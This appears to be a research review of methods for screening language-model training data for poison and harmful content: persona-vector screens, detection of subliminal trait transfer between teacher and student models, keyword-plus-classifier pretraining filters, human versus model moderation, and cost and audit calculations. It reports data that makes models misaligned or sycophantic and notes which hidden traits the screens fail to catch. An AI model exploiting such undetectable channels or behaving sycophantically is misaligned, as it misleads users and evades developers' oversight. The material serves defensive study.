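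Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested this method on data that was false but contained nothing harmful. Training on such data can make a model misaligned, meaning here that it gives harmful or otherwise troubling answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to maths problems. After training on slightly wrong answers, 4% of the model's responses were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the most absurd ones. The persona vectors seemed to give some warning, because datasets with more absurd answers extended further along the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism.

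A second experiment showed the limits of that warning. For each of 12 facts from recent news, the researchers created two datasets that asserted the same false version. They produced one by telling a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false, and the other by giving the model a coherent story about a world in which the false version was true. They left these instructions out of the training data. For 11 of the 12 facts, the story-based dataset caused less misalignment.

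The persona vectors did not distinguish the two kinds of dataset. Both scored higher than matched datasets of true statements on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, and by similar amounts. The screen therefore detected that the data was false, but not how much damage it would do.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Misalignment was greatest in models that still represented the true fact internally after learning to state the false one. Among the models taught by direct instruction, the correlation between misalignment and this retained belief was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. The screen uses the model as it is before fine-tuning, when nobody can know how much of the old belief will remain.

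Ordinary content filters did worse, missing almost all of the false-fact data. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of the items in any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o, asked to judge harm, flagged at most 1.2%. But both flagged 76% to 99% of the items in datasets of openly bad medical and financial advice.

The researchers also warn that the method detects only traits that someone has chosen in advance, eight in their case. A dataset that causes an unexpected kind of failure could pass. They also compared each false dataset with a true one written in the same way, which few screeners will be able to do. Without such a match, a difference in subject or style might look like a difference in traits.

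Persona-vector screening needs access to a model's activations, a list of traits and a suitable comparison dataset, but no retraining. In this form, it gives results only for whole datasets. A screener could calculate a separate average for each website or contributor, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test whether that would find the source of a problem.

### Data that passes on a hidden trait

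The case of the number lists that led a model to answer in German resembles subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described. In one of their experiments, a "teacher" model told to love owls wrote number sequences. A "student" model that started from the same parameters came to prefer owls too after training on those sequences. Comparing examples within such a dataset may not help, because the teacher wrote all of them and any of them may carry the trait.

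Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, compare whole datasets instead. They assume that a teacher passes on its trait in much the same way on every task, while the skills a student learns vary by task. They have one teacher generate datasets for several tasks, fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model on each, and record how each copy's parameters change. Then they look for a direction in which all the copies' parameters moved by similar amounts.

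In a simplified example with three datasets, suppose the copies move by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 5 and 8 in the direction of some skill. The average movement is larger for the skill, at 5 compared with 1 for the trait. Dividing each average by the variance in that direction reverses the order. The trait's variance is only 0.0067, which gives 150, while the skill's variance is 6, which gives 0.83. The actual method does the equivalent for all directions at once.

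Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The hidden traits were preferences for various animals, and the ten tasks included number sequences, reasoning problems and news summaries. They calculated the direction from nine tasks and applied it to the model trained on the tenth. Removing the movement in that direction suppressed the preference for the animal with little or no loss of performance on the task. Pushing the model far along the same direction made it mention the animal when asked unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. A screener can therefore discover the trait without suspecting it beforehand.

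However, the method always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so somebody has to steer the model along it and judge whether the change in behaviour is a problem. Egan and colleagues used one model and gave the teacher the same instruction for every task. They didn't test traits that appear only under certain conditions, as backdoors do.

The method needs no clean references or known target behaviour, but it does need several varied datasets from the same teacher and a trial fine-tuning run on each before it can be used. It does not identify bad examples or bad datasets.

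Detecting a hidden trait before any training is harder. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) tested a score for this called coverage. It compares the direction the teacher's parameters moved when the teacher acquired the trait with the direction of the student's first training step, which is calculated without training the student. If the two directions are similar, the student should pick up the trait.

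Coverage closely tracked the amount of transfer in a small neural network that learned to recognise digits from a teacher's responses to random noise. Across 54 kinds of noise, the rank correlation between the two was 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Madl also used coverage to predict the student's accuracy for five new kinds of noise, and the predictions were off by about six percentage points on average.

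The coverage score failed in pretrained language models. Madl trained a teacher to favour a word such as "seven" and excluded that word from everything the student was trained to imitate. The student's probability of producing the word still rose from less than 0.01% to about 50%. The model's output layer represents "six", "eight" and "nine" in much the same way as "seven", so learning the teacher's raised probabilities for those words also raised the probability of "seven". When the student started from a different base model, it picked up the preference just as strongly even though coverage was only a quarter as high, so a screener who trusted the low score would have passed the data as safe.

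These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which contain much more information than ordinary text. When Madl instead trained students on number sequences that the teacher had written, the probability of the teacher's favourite digit rose from 0.015% to about 1.7%, which is more than a hundredfold increase but a much weaker effect than training on the probabilities produced.

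Coverage was also of little use for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's claims even when they are false. Madl excluded words of agreement and correction from training, and the student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy, but coverage was only slightly above zero, too weak to support a threshold. Even where the score works, the screener needs the teacher's parameters from before and after it acquired the trait, which someone who receives only a dataset won't have.

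Madl concludes that "no validated pre-training screen exists" for any naturally occurring form of subliminal learning in the study. A preference for a single word can at least be detected after training, because the word becomes unusually probable. None of Madl's checks detected the sycophancy, before or after training, so the main remaining safeguard is to control the teacher models that supply the data.

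## Comparing pooled screening with checking every item

Some poison can be found only by comparing many examples. For harmful examples and poison that leaves visible traces, a screener can check every item instead of using pools, either with an automatic filter or with human readers.

Developers usually filter their training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes automatically filtering a model's pretraining corpus for sexual content and personal data. But public accounts are rarely detailed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that several leading developers had mentioned filtering but none had said precisely what they removed or how they judged the result, and it gives these details for its own filtering.

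### A word list followed by a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. As a safer stand-in for weapons knowledge, they targeted specialist topics close to it, such as the genetic modification of viruses. The filter worked as follows:

1. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the target topics, then checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk. The team kept only terms that were fairly specific to those papers, which left 6,178.
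2. A program searched every document for these terms and approved any document with fewer than two.
3. In the strict version, the filter deleted all the other documents. In the milder version, it passed them to ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team had fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. This classifier scored long documents in chunks and deleted a document if any chunk scored above a threshold.

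(The paper words the rule as "more than two" terms in one place, but EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post also gives two or more.)

The rule in step 2 is a flag count, with the document as the pool and its words as the items. Because the threshold is always two, long documents are more likely to reach it by chance. If harmless text contains one blocked term per 5,000 words on average and the terms occur independently, a 1,000-word document has a 1.8% chance of containing two or more, and a 10,000-word document has a 59% chance. A threshold that rose with length would avoid this but could miss a short dangerous passage in a long document.

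The strict version removed 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining data and 9.36% of those in the annealing data, a smaller and more scientific collection used at the end of training. When the classifier made the final decision on the annealing data, the share removed fell to 4.96%. A much higher classifier threshold lowered the shares to 0.94% of the main data and 2.02% of the annealing data.

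In tests on labelled documents, the word list caught 98% of those on the target topics, and between 44% and 58% of its flags were correct. These results don't transfer directly to web pages. Most of the target documents were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them, and the word list came from papers in the same collection. The 44% and 58% figures come from test sets in which more than a third of the documents were on the target topics. In the set that gave 44%, about a third of the clean documents were web pages the team had chosen because the word list flagged them.

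Building and running the two-step filter took 0.83% as many calculations as training the model. Scanning documents took less than a third of those calculations, and preparation, mostly by Llama, took the rest. The filtering run occupied 80 graphics processors for a day and a half, or about 2,900 processor-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training. Filtering therefore added 18% in processor-hours, a larger share than in calculations, probably because it used the processors less efficiently.

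### What filtering did to the trained models

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. They measured dangerous knowledge with questions from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a separate completion test, they didn't show the model the options together and instead checked which answer it gave the highest probability. Guessing scores about 25% on both tests.

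| Filter | Dangerous knowledge, multiple choice | Dangerous knowledge, completion | General ability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering lowered the completion score to the level of guessing and cut the multiple-choice score's margin above that level by about 40%. Using the word list alone lowered the average score on four tests of general ability by half a percentage point. Adding the classifier appears to have raised that average, but almost all of the gain came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The gain may be noise, since there seems to have been only one training run per setting.

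*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller effect from a filter at Anthropic. The filter removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way down to the score expected from random guessing. Tests of harmless abilities showed no significant loss.

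Models trained on filtered data can still gain the missing knowledge later. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the target topics, but could use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. *DETER* (2026) reports much weaker resistance for models trained without medical text. After training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, its largest filtered model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. These results do not directly conflict, because predicting medical text is a different test from answering specialist questions.

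Filtering also seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs particular documents to learn precise facts, but not to behave in a toxic or overly compliant way. None of these studies tested whether a filter stops deliberately poisoned examples.

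### When a cheap first filter makes pooling unnecessary

Pooling and a cheap first filter have the same purpose, which is to reserve an expensive test for a small part of the collection. Suppose the cheap filter costs a fraction *c* of the expensive test and flags a share *r* of the items. Checking every item with the cheap filter and the flagged ones with the expensive test then costs

*c* + *r*

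per item, where 1 is the cost of the expensive test. Searching for words costs almost nothing, so O'Brien and colleagues' word list brings the total to about 0.084.

At a prevalence of 0.1%, Dorfman's procedure under ideal conditions takes 6.3% as much computation as checking every item. With the feature merging used for images, it takes at least 28%. With a text classifier that has to read every word of a pool, it takes more computation than checking every item. A word list therefore takes far less computation than any pooled test available for text. It also avoids dilution, since a blocked term counts the same whatever the neighbouring documents contain.

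The keyword filter still limits what the whole screen can find. A document that describes a dangerous method in everyday words or another language may contain none of the blocked terms, so it would never reach the classifier. Pooling remains worth considering when bad items have no marker that a simple filter can detect and the classifier can test several items together with little more compute than it needs for one. Some image classifiers meet both conditions. Pooling is also unavoidable when the test only works on groups, as when it involves training models on subsets of the data.

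Adding a second classifier that does better in tests can make a filter worse. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on synthetic documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions had an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model had 0.94. Sonnet cost too much to run on the whole corpus, so they ran the small model on every document and tried Sonnet as a second step. Models trained on data filtered this way scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with the small model alone worked better than using both. Chen and colleagues suggest that the real documents differed from the synthetic ones, and that written instructions may not capture a definition of harm as well as labelled examples do.

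### How reliably people review

People disagree about what counts as bad, even with the same instructions. Two trained research assistants labelled the tweets that Pipal and colleagues used and disagreed on 6% to 21% of labels, depending on the question. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, ranged from 0.63 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement.

When bad documents are rare, two reviewers can agree on almost every document and still disagree about which ones are bad. Suppose each reviewer marks 100 of 10,000 documents as bad, and 50 of these are the same. They agree on 99% of all documents, but on only 50 of the 150 that at least one of them marked, which is an overlap of 0.33. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) collected overlaps of 0.16 to 0.35 between professional document reviewers. When one expert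 judged the same documents twice, the overlap was 0.60 to 0.81.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 cases with breast cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in normal work than in that session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. In a mock baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made misses four times as common.

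One reason is that searchers decide more quickly that nothing is there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they also look at fewer objects in each image. Training does not prevent the problem, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as hard to reduce. Of seven remedies tried in one series, the only one that helped was short periods when targets were common and searchers got feedback, and this also increased false alarms.

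*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no rise in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was relatively easy. All these studies used images, so they give only a rough idea of how many bad documents a reader would miss, but they do suggest that readers would miss fewer blatant examples than subtle ones.

There is less direct evidence on fatigue. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points to experiments on vigilance, in which people watch for brief signals and tend to miss rare ones. But a document stays on the screen until the reader moves on, so those experiments are an imperfect guide to a long day of reading.

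The work can also harm reviewers. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews with moderators as evidence that disturbing material damages their well-being. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) cites a report by Equidem, a labour-rights organisation, on the human cost of moderation and data labelling.

### Machine-assisted review of legal documents

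For years, lawyers have compared machine-assisted review with reading every document, because a lawsuit may require them to find all the relevant ones among hundreds of thousands. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, analysed a public competition held in 2009, in which two teams using machine assistance got better results than the official reviewers could have achieved by reading the whole collection.

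The searches in that competition resemble screening more closely than most tests do, because only 0.3% to 1.5% of the 569,034 emails were relevant to each request. The machine-assisted results ranged from finding 86.5% of the relevant emails, with 67.3% of selections correct, to finding 69.2%, with 88.4% correct.

A more recent comparison shows how easily such figures mislead. A law firm tested a generative AI tool against an older machine-learning tool on 45,004 documents about the opioid industry. An expert judged a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 relevant. The reported sensitivities were 88% for the AI tool and 64% for the older one.

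Cormack and Grossman show that the tools were doing different jobs. A document that the older tool selected counted as found only if junior lawyers also judged it relevant, while the AI tool's selections counted directly. The lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, which limited the older tool's score to about two thirds. With the lawyers' check applied to both tools, the sensitivities were 64% for the older tool and 59.5% for the AI tool. Without it, they were 97% and 88%. (The older tool got its 97% by selecting about three quarters of the collection.)

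Cormack and Grossman also tested a method they had developed themselves, in which people label a small sample and a classifier learns to label the rest. When trained on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' judgements, the classifier agreed with the expert slightly more than the lawyers did, with an overlap of 0.36 compared with 0.32. In this test, 7.3% of the documents were relevant. For rarer items, the screener would have to add known examples to the sample.

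### Language models compared with human moderators

In Levi and colleagues' study, professional reviewers were more accurate than language models but much more expensive. The reviewers and six models looked for drugs, violence and content for children in 1,500 social-media videos. The reviewers had an F1 score of 0.98 and cost $974, while the best models scored 0.91 and cost $28 to $56.

The test favours people, because a senior colleague set the standard by checking the reviewers' own labels. The researchers also work for a company that sells such reviews, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. Even so, one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, found 98% of the risky videos, compared with 97% for the reviewers. Judging from the published figures, it also flagged about 23% of the safe videos, while people flagged about 2%. These false alarms had little effect on the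 F1 score because more than half of the videos were risky, but in a screen for rare items they would far outnumber the correct flags.

Many of the models' errors came from missing context. All six labelled a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two made the same mistake with a lawn-care company's video titled "grass dealer". The models generally did worse in languages other than English. Human reviewers also made mistakes, including one who failed to mark a video about a fictional serial killer as violent when all the models did.

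Models can do better than people at applying detailed written rules. In *Better Bill GPT* (2025), which tested reviewers of lawyers' invoices, the best models had an F-score of 81% on individual lines, compared with 43% for the best human group. Deciding what the rules should be is a different task. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* argues that moderation also needs deliberation, appeals and interpretation of a community's values, and that people should do this work. A screener faces similar decisions, for example when a biology textbook contains a passage that could be misused.

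It is sensible to let a model handle the clear cases and give people the doubtful ones. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does this by predicting when a model is likely to be wrong and weighing the cost of an error against the cost of a human review. If reading a document costs $0.50 and an error would cost $50, a person should read any document that the model has more than a 1% chance of misclassifying, assuming the person gets it right.

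Neither people nor models reliably recognise poison that looks like ordinary data, such as the poisoned maths questions or the lists of numbers that led a model to answer in German. The evidence is not in the individual items, so reading them more slowly would not help. The screener needs other evidence, such as who supplied the data or how many near-copies it contains.

### What it costs to screen 10 million documents

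Suppose a collection has 10 million documents and 0.1% of them, or 10,000, are bad in a way that a reader can recognise. If a reader takes one minute per document and costs $30 an hour, each reading costs $0.50, compared with $0.65 per video in Levi and colleagues' test. One minute is only enough to skim a document. O'Brien and colleagues' documents averaged about 1,220 tokens, or about 900 words, so reading one properly would take about four minutes and cost four times as much.

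The automatic classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% on single documents. The pooled test, run on pools of 32 random documents, has the same sensitivity and a false positive rate of 2%, which is optimistic for text. In the last two rows of the table, a second classifier with the same error rates as the first checks the flagged documents before anyone reads them, and its errors are independent of the first test's.

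| Procedure | Documents read | Cost of reading | Bad documents that reach a reader | Share of documents read that are bad |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People read everything | 10,000,000 | $5,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Per-item filter, then people | 109,400 | $54,700 | 9,500 | 8.7% |
| Pools, then people | 493,000 | $246,500 | 9,500 | 1.9% |
| Per-item filter, second classifier, then people | 10,000 | $5,000 | 9,025 | 90% |
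| Pools, second classifier, then people | 13,900 | $6,900 | 9,025 | 65% |

One person would need more than 80 working years to read everything. People would miss some bad documents under any procedure, but they would probably miss them most often when reading everything, because bad documents would be the smallest share of what they read.

Running the classifier costs little by comparison. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run would cost about $8,600 for about 500 million documents, or less than $200 for 10 million. Using a language model to grade each document in its own prompt, with cached instructions, would cost roughly $1,300 to $13,500 at the prices Pipal and colleagues list.

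Pooled screening therefore makes little sense here if people read the flagged pools directly. It would usually save at most a few thousand dollars of computing but add $191,800 of reading, because people would have to read all 32 documents in each flagged pool. Even if testing a pool cost no more than testing one document, pooling would be cheaper only if each test cost more than about two cents. In Hilbig's tests, GPT-5.5, a flagship model, cost $71 for 16,425 short classifications, or less than half a cent each.

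Pooling compares better with checking every item when a second classifier does the retests. If testing a pool cost no more than testing one document, this procedure would be cheaper than checking every item when a test cost more than about 0.02 cents. With the most expensive language model in Pipal and colleagues' list, it would save about $10,000. But the saving depends on a cheap way to merge texts while keeping a sensitivity of 95%, which nobody has demonstrated.

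With all of these procedures, readers still see at least 90% of the bad documents. These also make up a larger share of what they read, because the filter removes clean documents. To reduce this exposure, the screener can delete the highest-scoring documents automatically and have people read only a sample of them. O'Brien and colleagues deleted everything that their filter rejected, without human review.

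### Auditing the documents that passed

To find the documents a filter missed, a screener has to examine those that passed. Chen and colleagues read samples of flagged documents and found that the flags were correct, but this check does not reveal what the filter missed.

The simplest audit is to read a random sample. As in acceptance sampling, if a sample of 3,000 documents contains no bad ones, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of the documents in the dataset are bad.

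In a collection of 10 million, that still allows 10,000 bad documents, as many as the example contained before screening. The audit is also a weak test of how well the filter worked. A sample of 3,000 would contain no bad documents 22% of the time if the filter had missed 5,000 of them, and 86% of the time if it had missed 500.

Planted poison is much harder to rule out. If 250 poisoned documents remain among 10 million, a sample of 120,000 would contain three of them on average and have about a 95% chance of containing at least one. Reading the sample at one minute per document would take 2,000 hours and cost $60,000, more than reading everything the per-item filter flagged. Readers would also miss the poison if it looked like ordinary text.

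These limits assume that readers recognise every bad document in the sample. If they miss 30% of them, finding none in 3,000 only shows that prevalence is below about 0.14%. Having two people read each document independently would reduce misses, although both may overlook the same subtle examples.

Reading more of the documents that scored just below the filter's threshold usually finds more of the bad ones it missed. If 200,000 documents fall in this range and a reader finds four bad ones in a random sample of 2,000, the range contains an estimated 400. The screener still has to sample the other 9.7 million or so, because a filter can give a very low score to a kind of bad document it has not learned to recognise. Even if a random sample of 1,000 of those contained no bad documents, there could still be about 29,000 among them.

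Planting known bad documents before screening gives a more useful estimate for the same effort. Suppose the screener plants 300, and the filter and readers together find 261, or 87%. If they also find 8,700 bad documents that were already in the collection, about 1,300 probably remain, since 8,700 × 0.13 / 0.87 = 1,300. Unlike a test of the classifier alone, this estimate accounts for the readers' mistakes. The more closely the planted documents resemble the unknown ones, the more accurate it is. The screener must remove every planted document before training.

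Testing the trained model provides another check. A test such as WMDP can show whether the model has learned what the filter was meant to remove, even if nobody knows which documents it came from. But such a test can detect a backdoor only if it happens to include the trigger.

### Setting up a fair comparison

To compare pooling with a per-item filter on a particular dataset, the screener should run both on the same documents, at a realistic prevalence of bad documents. Many test sets contain a large share of bad items to reduce labelling work. If 10% of documents were bad, about 97% of random pools of 32 would contain at least one, and pooling would look useless. A collection of 300,000 documents with 300 known bad ones keeps the prevalence at 0.1% and still has enough bad documents for a reasonable estimate of sensitivity. Hilbig's advice to validate a classifier on 100 to 300 hand-labelled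 cases suits common categories, but at this prevalence a random sample of 300 would usually contain no bad documents.

The reference labels used to score the methods should not come from any of the methods under comparison. In Levi and colleagues' test, the reference labels began with those of the human reviewers, who then scored best. *DETER* warns of a similar problem with automatic filters. One classifier both selected its training data and defined some of its test sets, so the two may share blind spots. Instead, two people should judge documents independently, without knowing which method flagged them, and a third should settle disagreements. They should read everything that any method flagged, along with a random sample of the rest. The documents should also be real, since the classifier that did best on Chen and colleagues' synthetic documents made their filter worse.

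The screener must compare the methods on the same task, with a final human check for all of them or for none. The screener should also compare them at several thresholds, because a method can have higher sensitivity just by flagging more documents. The margin of error also matters. The legal comparison had 73 relevant documents, and the 64% sensitivity had a 95% range of 52% to 75%.

The comparison should also give each method the same budget, including the cost of preparing it. In the example of 10 million documents, $54,700 for reading would let people check every document flagged by the per-item filter, including 9,500 bad ones. The same money would let them read only 22% of the documents in flagged pools, including about 2,100 bad ones. If they spent it reading documents at random, they would cover about 1% of the collection and see about 110 of the 10,000 bad documents.
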